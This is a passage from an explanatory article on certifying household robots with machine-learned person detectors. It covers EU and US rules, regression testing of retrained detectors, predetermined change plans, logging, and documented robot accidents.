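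Manufacturers can also respond after the sale. According to Ullrich and colleagues, when an assumption turns out to be wrong, manufacturers can either narrow the conditions of use until it holds again or change the system. Nolte and colleagues want manufacturers to monitor their products in the field and, in severe cases, take the whole fleet out of service until they have fixed the problem. These measures shorten the time during which an unknown condition can hurt people, but manufacturers may discover the condition only after it has injured a child.

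The objection is therefore correct, and a manufacturer shouldn't claim to have closed the gap. It can make the gap less dangerous by limiting the harm the robot can do to someone it fails to detect. A robot that rolls against a child in a paddling pool at 0.1 m/s would frighten the child, and the parents could report the fault to the manufacturer. At full speed with a knife in its gripper, the robot could seriously injure or kill the child before anyone corrected the safety case.

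## Certifying the robot and keeping it certified after updates

The manufacturer may be the only one who reads a household robot's safety case. In the European Union, manufacturers assess most machines themselves, and in the United States no federal agency approves household robots before sale. EU law requires an outside check of some learned safety systems, but experts disagree about whether the requirement covers a detector that stops learning before it leaves the factory.

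### Who assesses the robot in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Before selling a machine, the manufacturer has to document how it meets the essential health and safety requirements, carry out a conformity assessment, sign a declaration and affix the CE mark. Following harmonised standards, which are European standards whose references the European Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, makes this easier because a machine that conforms to one is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

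Annex I of the regulation, a list of riskier products, determines who does the assessment:

- If the product is not on the list, the manufacturer assesses it.
- If it is in Part B, the manufacturer may assess it only by following harmonised standards or Commission specifications that are written for that category and cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.
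- If it is in Part A, a notified body always has to be involved.

Part A includes machines whose safety functions rely on embedded systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Part B includes protective devices that detect people.

Some household robots fall outside the regulation. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that come under EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment. According to the preamble, these include washing machines with Wi-Fi, so a robot vacuum cleaner with Wi-Fi is very probably excluded too. The tidying robot is harder to classify, because tidying is housework but a 30 kg machine with an arm has little in common with a washing machine. If the authorities accepted it as an appliance, the rule on self-evolving systems would not apply, but a cautious manufacturer would treat it as machinery.

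| Product | Who assesses its safety |
|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaner with Wi-Fi | The manufacturer, under radio equipment law |
| Tidying robot whose safety functions use no machine learning | The manufacturer |
| Tidying robot with a built-in safety detector that keeps learning in the home | A notified body, for the detector |
| Tidying robot with a built-in safety detector frozen before sale | Disputed |
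| Frozen person detector sold separately as a safety device | A notified body, unless suitable harmonised standards cover every requirement |

If a frozen detector does not count as self-evolving, the last two rows imply that a supplier selling the detector separately may need a notified body, even though a robot maker that builds the same detector into its own product doesn't. Standards are unlikely to remove the supplier's need for this outside check soon. Participants in the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) worried that existing standards cover the AI requirements only partly. The Commission was reviewing about 670 standards and planned to restrict them where they fall short.

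### Whether a frozen detector is "self-evolving"

Read literally, the phrase seems to exclude a frozen detector, because the detector's behaviour doesn't evolve after sale. The preamble partly supports this reading. It exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen detector meets the first condition but fits the second poorly, because its behaviour comes from training rather than programming.

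The certification company Intertek (2025) favours a broader reading based on capability, in which a system still counts as self-evolving if it learned before sale and was designed to adapt its behaviour based on that learning. Intertek acknowledges that most models have fixed parameters once in use. It would also gain certification customers if its reading prevailed. *Control systems in the new regulation*, from the French technical publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur, treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties. If a system needs both to fall under Part A, a frozen detector falls outside it because it uses machine learning but does not evolve.

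The strongest argument for the broader reading is the EU's stated reason for the rule. The preamble mentions data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as characteristics that could increase the risk. A frozen detector depends on its training data and is as opaque as one that keeps learning, and mislabeling a child as a blanket is equally dangerous in either case. But the narrower reading fits the wording better, and a court might hesitate to impose a duty that the text does not clearly state.

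The Commission's guide to the regulation could help, but it will not be binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the expert group approved the first four chapters, which cover subjects such as cybersecurity and vibration, on 5 November 2026. The editors had not yet agreed on the part about AI safety functions. A manufacturer planning to start selling in early 2027 should therefore ask a notified body in writing how it would treat the detector.

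### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes its own duties on high-risk systems, including duties on training data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. An AI system in a product is high-risk if the relevant product law requires an outside assessment and the system is either a safety component or the product itself. These duties were due to apply to products from 2 August 2027.

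The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this shortly before the AI Act's general start date. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. It postponed the high-risk duties for products by a year, to 2 August 2028, and moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, so most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission has to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

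The new requirements will cover only systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, so the dispute over frozen detectors also affects who must meet them. If a built-in frozen detector doesn't need assessment by a notified body, it isn't high-risk, and its manufacturer wouldn't have to meet the 2028 requirements either.

Robot vacuum cleaners with Wi-Fi will mostly avoid the high-risk duties for a different reason. Radio equipment law remains in Section A, but under the Omnibus, an outside assessment required only because of radio interference or similar problems doesn't make a product's AI high-risk.

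*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) criticises the change for leaving AI safeguards for machinery in limbo until August 2028. It describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker, so the emergency brake never engages, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. It also argues that standards cannot create protection that the law doesn't guarantee. "Limbo" somewhat overstates the gap, because the Machinery Regulation's own safety requirements will apply from January 2027, but the detailed duties on data and on monitoring after sale will be missing for another year and a half.

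They also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exempt systems such as AI-supported braking. The Omnibus excludes AI used solely for convenience or efficiency, but the definition still covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. So if a mistake by the tidying robot's detector can put a heart tablet in the toy box, the detector is a safety component even if the manufacturer describes it as a convenience feature.

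### Certification and recalls in the United States

Certification to UL 3300 is voluntary, but a manufacturer may want it because a retailer or insurer asks for it, or because it helps in a lawsuit. The certifier tests a sample against the standard and typically inspects the factory from time to time to check that production still matches the sample.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) acts mostly after a product is sold. A company must report to the agency within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The agency can negotiate a recall or, after a hearing, order the company to repair or replace the product or refund its price. Companies carry out most recalls voluntarily. This system works tolerably well for a battery that catches fire, because the owner notices the fire, but owners rarely notice when a robot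 fails to detect something and no contact follows.

In a 2021 report on AI and machine learning in consumer products, CPSC staff proposed a way to find out whether a product contains AI and whether the AI could contribute to a hazard, but the report created no duties for manufacturers. The standards organisation ASTM International also has a guide to the safety of connected consumer products, F3463, which it revised in 2025 to cover AI. ASTM guides offer information and options without prescribing a course of action, so a manufacturer can follow F3463 without having to meet a limit on its robot's miss rate.

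### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers one version of a product, used under stated conditions, and the functions the assessor examined. For the tidying robot, it might cover the emergency stop, the bumper and the speed limit with the software installed in March. It might not cover the camera, even if the box shows the robot stopping for a baby.

When a notified body has taken part in assessing a robot, its four-digit number follows the CE mark. But if the robot has an embedded self-evolving system, the body only has to assess that system, and the manufacturer assesses the arm, the wheels and the brakes. A CE mark without a number usually means that no outside body assessed the robot under the Machinery Regulation.

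Panasonic's Resyone was one of the first products certified to ISO 13482, in 2014. It is a care bed operated by a caregiver, and half of it separates to form a wheelchair. Its certificate shows that a care product can meet the standard, but is no evidence about learned perception, because the bed doesn't have to recognise anyone. A tidying robot could be certified to the same standard without its detector being assessed, for example if the manufacturer relied on low speed and padding for safety. To find out, buyers can ask for the list of safety functions and the software version.

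Certificates issued under the 2006 directive remain valid until they expire. According to the European Commission, a product with such a certificate must still meet any new requirements that apply to it, and a notified body can issue a supplementary certificate that covers only AI, only cybersecurity, or both. A robot may therefore have two certificates, issued at different times, that cover different parts of its safety.

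### An update that improves the average

Suppose owners complain that the tidying robot keeps stopping for the dog. The manufacturer adds thousands of dog pictures to the training data and retrains the detector. The new detector handles dogs well but sometimes labels a child on all fours "dog", and the robot only slows down for dogs instead of stopping.

The manufacturer compares both versions on 20,000 recorded encounters with people. This example uses miss rates far above the robot's limit so that the numbers are easy to follow.

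| People in the recordings | Encounters | Missed by old version | Missed by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling children | 1,000 | 5 (0.5%) | 20 (2%) |
| Everyone else | 19,000 | 95 (0.5%) | 38 (0.2%) |
| Total | 20,000 | 100 (0.5%) | 58 (0.29%) |

Total misses fall by 42%, while misses of crawling children quadruple. A team that looks only at the bottom row would release the update.

The regression test that catches this runs both versions on the same recordings and compares their results cell by cell. Suppose both versions miss the same three crawling children, the new version alone misses another 17, and the old version alone misses another two. If the versions were equally good, each of these 19 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of at least 17 going against the new version would be about 1 in 2,700.

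The test needs enough recordings of crawling children to reveal how often the detector misses them. A detector that misses 2% of crawling children has a 36% chance of missing none in 50 recordings, but only about a 0.2% chance in 300.

Even if the new version passes the regression test, the manufacturer still needs recordings from fresh homes to prove that it meets its limit. A failure is more informative, because if the new version misses 17 children that the old one detected, the manufacturer has a good reason not to release it, however well it performs in other homes.

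Releasing the update to a few robots first is a poor substitute. With one encounter per robot per day, 100 robots have 1,400 encounters in two weeks. If 2% of those involve crawling children, a new version that misses 2% of crawling children has a 57% chance of detecting all 28. In a fleet of 10,000 robots, the same version would miss four crawling children a day, compared with one a day before the update.

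### Which rules catch the update

The Machinery Regulation's rule on "substantial modification" probably doesn't apply to this update. A change is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain new protective measures necessary. The manufacturer planned this update. Even if it hadn't, it could argue that restoring the old detector would be enough, with no new guard or sensor needed. The rule better suits a case where a workshop fits a stronger motor to someone else's machine.

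Other rules apply at different times:

| Rule | Effect on the retrained detector |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment before sale | Should already have considered the software updates that the manufacturer foresaw |
| Rules for series production | New robots sold with the new version must still meet the safety requirements |
| Notified body's type certificate, if there is one | The manufacturer reports changes that may affect conformity, and they need additional approval |
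| Duty to correct | Once the manufacturer has reason to believe that the robot doesn't conform, it must fix, withdraw or recall it |
| US certification | The certificate covers the version that the certifier examined |
| US reporting duty | Applies once information suggests a defect that could create a substantial hazard |

None of these EU provisions prescribes a regression test for each group of people. Without a notified body, the manufacturer decides how to test the update and whether the result is good enough. A team that looks only at average performance might not notice a problem affecting one group until a family complains.

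The 2028 requirements may help because they must reflect parts of the AI Act, including its article on quality management, which covers procedures for managing changes to high-risk systems. But they don't have to reflect the article on when a change requires a new conformity assessment. They will also apply only to high-risk systems, so they may again not cover a frozen built-in detector.

### Change plans agreed in advance

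If every retraining needed a full assessment, manufacturers would postpone improvements, including ones that protect children. As a compromise, American medical device law lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

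For the tidying robot, a plan could allow retraining with more pictures as long as the camera, the network design and the operating conditions stay the same. It could require that:

- the new version does no worse than the old one on crawling, lying or half-covered children
- it meets the miss limit in homes that the developers have not used before
- every confirmed miss from customers' homes becomes a permanent test case
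- the robot can return to the previous version within a day.

Picking up a new kind of object or working in darker rooms would be outside the plan and need a new assessment.

The Machinery Regulation already gives manufacturers a reason to plan updates, since a planned change can't be a substantial modification. But a plan that only the manufacturer has seen is a much weaker safeguard than one that a regulator or notified body has approved. A manufacturer could write "we will improve the detector from time to time" and then describe almost any update as planned.

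Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose extending this idea to continuous monitoring. Their preprint is an untested proposal from one company, Wybe Labs. It treats the certified state as a region *B* of permitted behaviour and measures how far the robot's current state *S*(*t*) has moved outside it:

Δ(*t*) = the shortest distance from *S*(*t*) to any point in *B*

If the region allows a detector to miss at most 0.5% of crawling children, the old detector is inside it and its distance is zero. The new detector is 1.5 percentage points outside, and its better average can't make up for that. Eide and Holt concede that nobody can measure the whole distance as a single number, and they propose monitoring substitutes such as software versions and sensor records.

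They also want to judge a robot by its worst confirmed behaviour. In their example, a robot that averages 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1 but once fell to 0.20 poses a different risk from one that consistently scores 0.60. A bad reading doesn't count until a second observation or a measurement check confirms it. Otherwise, sensor faults would eventually lower every robot's rating permanently. After recertification, confirmed failures become compulsory test scenes.

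ARC-2 distinguishes changes in the robot from changes in its surroundings. When a family has a baby, for example, the detector stays the same, but evidence from a home without children no longer applies. Eide and Holt would then recertify the robot or revise its stated operating conditions.

The main difficulty is that such monitoring can measure almost nothing when a miss is confident. Collisions and excessive force trigger an immediate response in ARC-2, but only after the robot has touched someone. For the tidying robot, the rule about the worst confirmed case would be most useful before release, as part of the regression test.

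### Logs and reports after an accident

Under the Machinery Regulation, the robot has to identify the software it needs to operate safely. A log must also show which versions of the safety software the robot received after sale, for five years after each upload. If the robot hit a child, an investigator could therefore find out whether it had the old or the new detector at the time.

Self-evolving systems must also record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. A frozen detector may also be exempt from this duty. Both logs are only for demonstrating conformity to a national authority that makes a reasoned request, so the regulation gives an injured child's parents no right to see them. This supports Ståhl and Romani's complaint about the forklift driver, who has no record to consult.

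Even a complete log may not explain an accident. If it contains only "dog, 0.97, slow down", nobody can tell whether there was a dog. The robot would have to save pictures too, and many families would dislike having their living room recorded. One compromise is for the robot to hold only the last 30 seconds of video and save that clip only when its bumper touches something. At 10 images a second and 50 kilobytes per image, the clip takes 15 megabytes, and it can stay on the robot until the family agrees to share it.

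If a robot presents a risk, its manufacturer must inform the authorities in the EU countries where it sold the robot and describe the fault and the correction. EU law on general product safety separately requires manufacturers to report accidents in which a consumer product kills or seriously injures someone.

These reports don't yet produce good statistics on accidents in homes. The Commission hired a contractor to analyse machinery accidents, partly to inform decisions about which products belong in Annex I. The available data mostly cover workplaces. The contractor tried to add the European Injury Database, which includes accidents elsewhere, but its structure was incompatible with the other data. Without data on household accidents, the Commission will find it harder to justify outside checks for household robots.

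### Injuries with and without a known cause

In January 2015, a woman in South Korea was sleeping on her floor when a robot vacuum sucked in her hair, and paramedics had to free her. Press reports did not establish whether the robot's sensors had missed her or whether it could recognise people at all.

Hedgehog injuries from robot mowers are better documented. Sophie Lund Rasmussen and colleagues tested 18 models on dead hedgehogs in 2021. All the mowers had to touch an animal before they reacted, and none detected the smallest juveniles. Some caused severe injuries and others none, so the design matters. In Germany, Anne Berger collected 370 cases of hedgehogs with cuts over about 16 months in 2022 and 2023. People rarely see these accidents, so it is often impossible to tell which machine was responsible or what its sensors detected.

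In the clearest dispute involving a child, a security robot weighing about 136 kg collided with a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California, in July 2016. His parents said it knocked him down and ran over his foot. The manufacturer, Knightscope, said the robot had swerved to avoid him and he ran into it. It also said the robot's sensors had registered no vibration alert, but this is weak evidence because a robot that fails to detect a child may also fail to record the contact. No public investigation settled which account was right.

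In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about six metres after another car had thrown her into its path. Engineers reconstructed the accident from the robotaxi's records and found that its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software. If a household robot kept only labels and version numbers, its manufacturer could not reconstruct an accident this way and would have to choose a remedy without knowing what went wrong.
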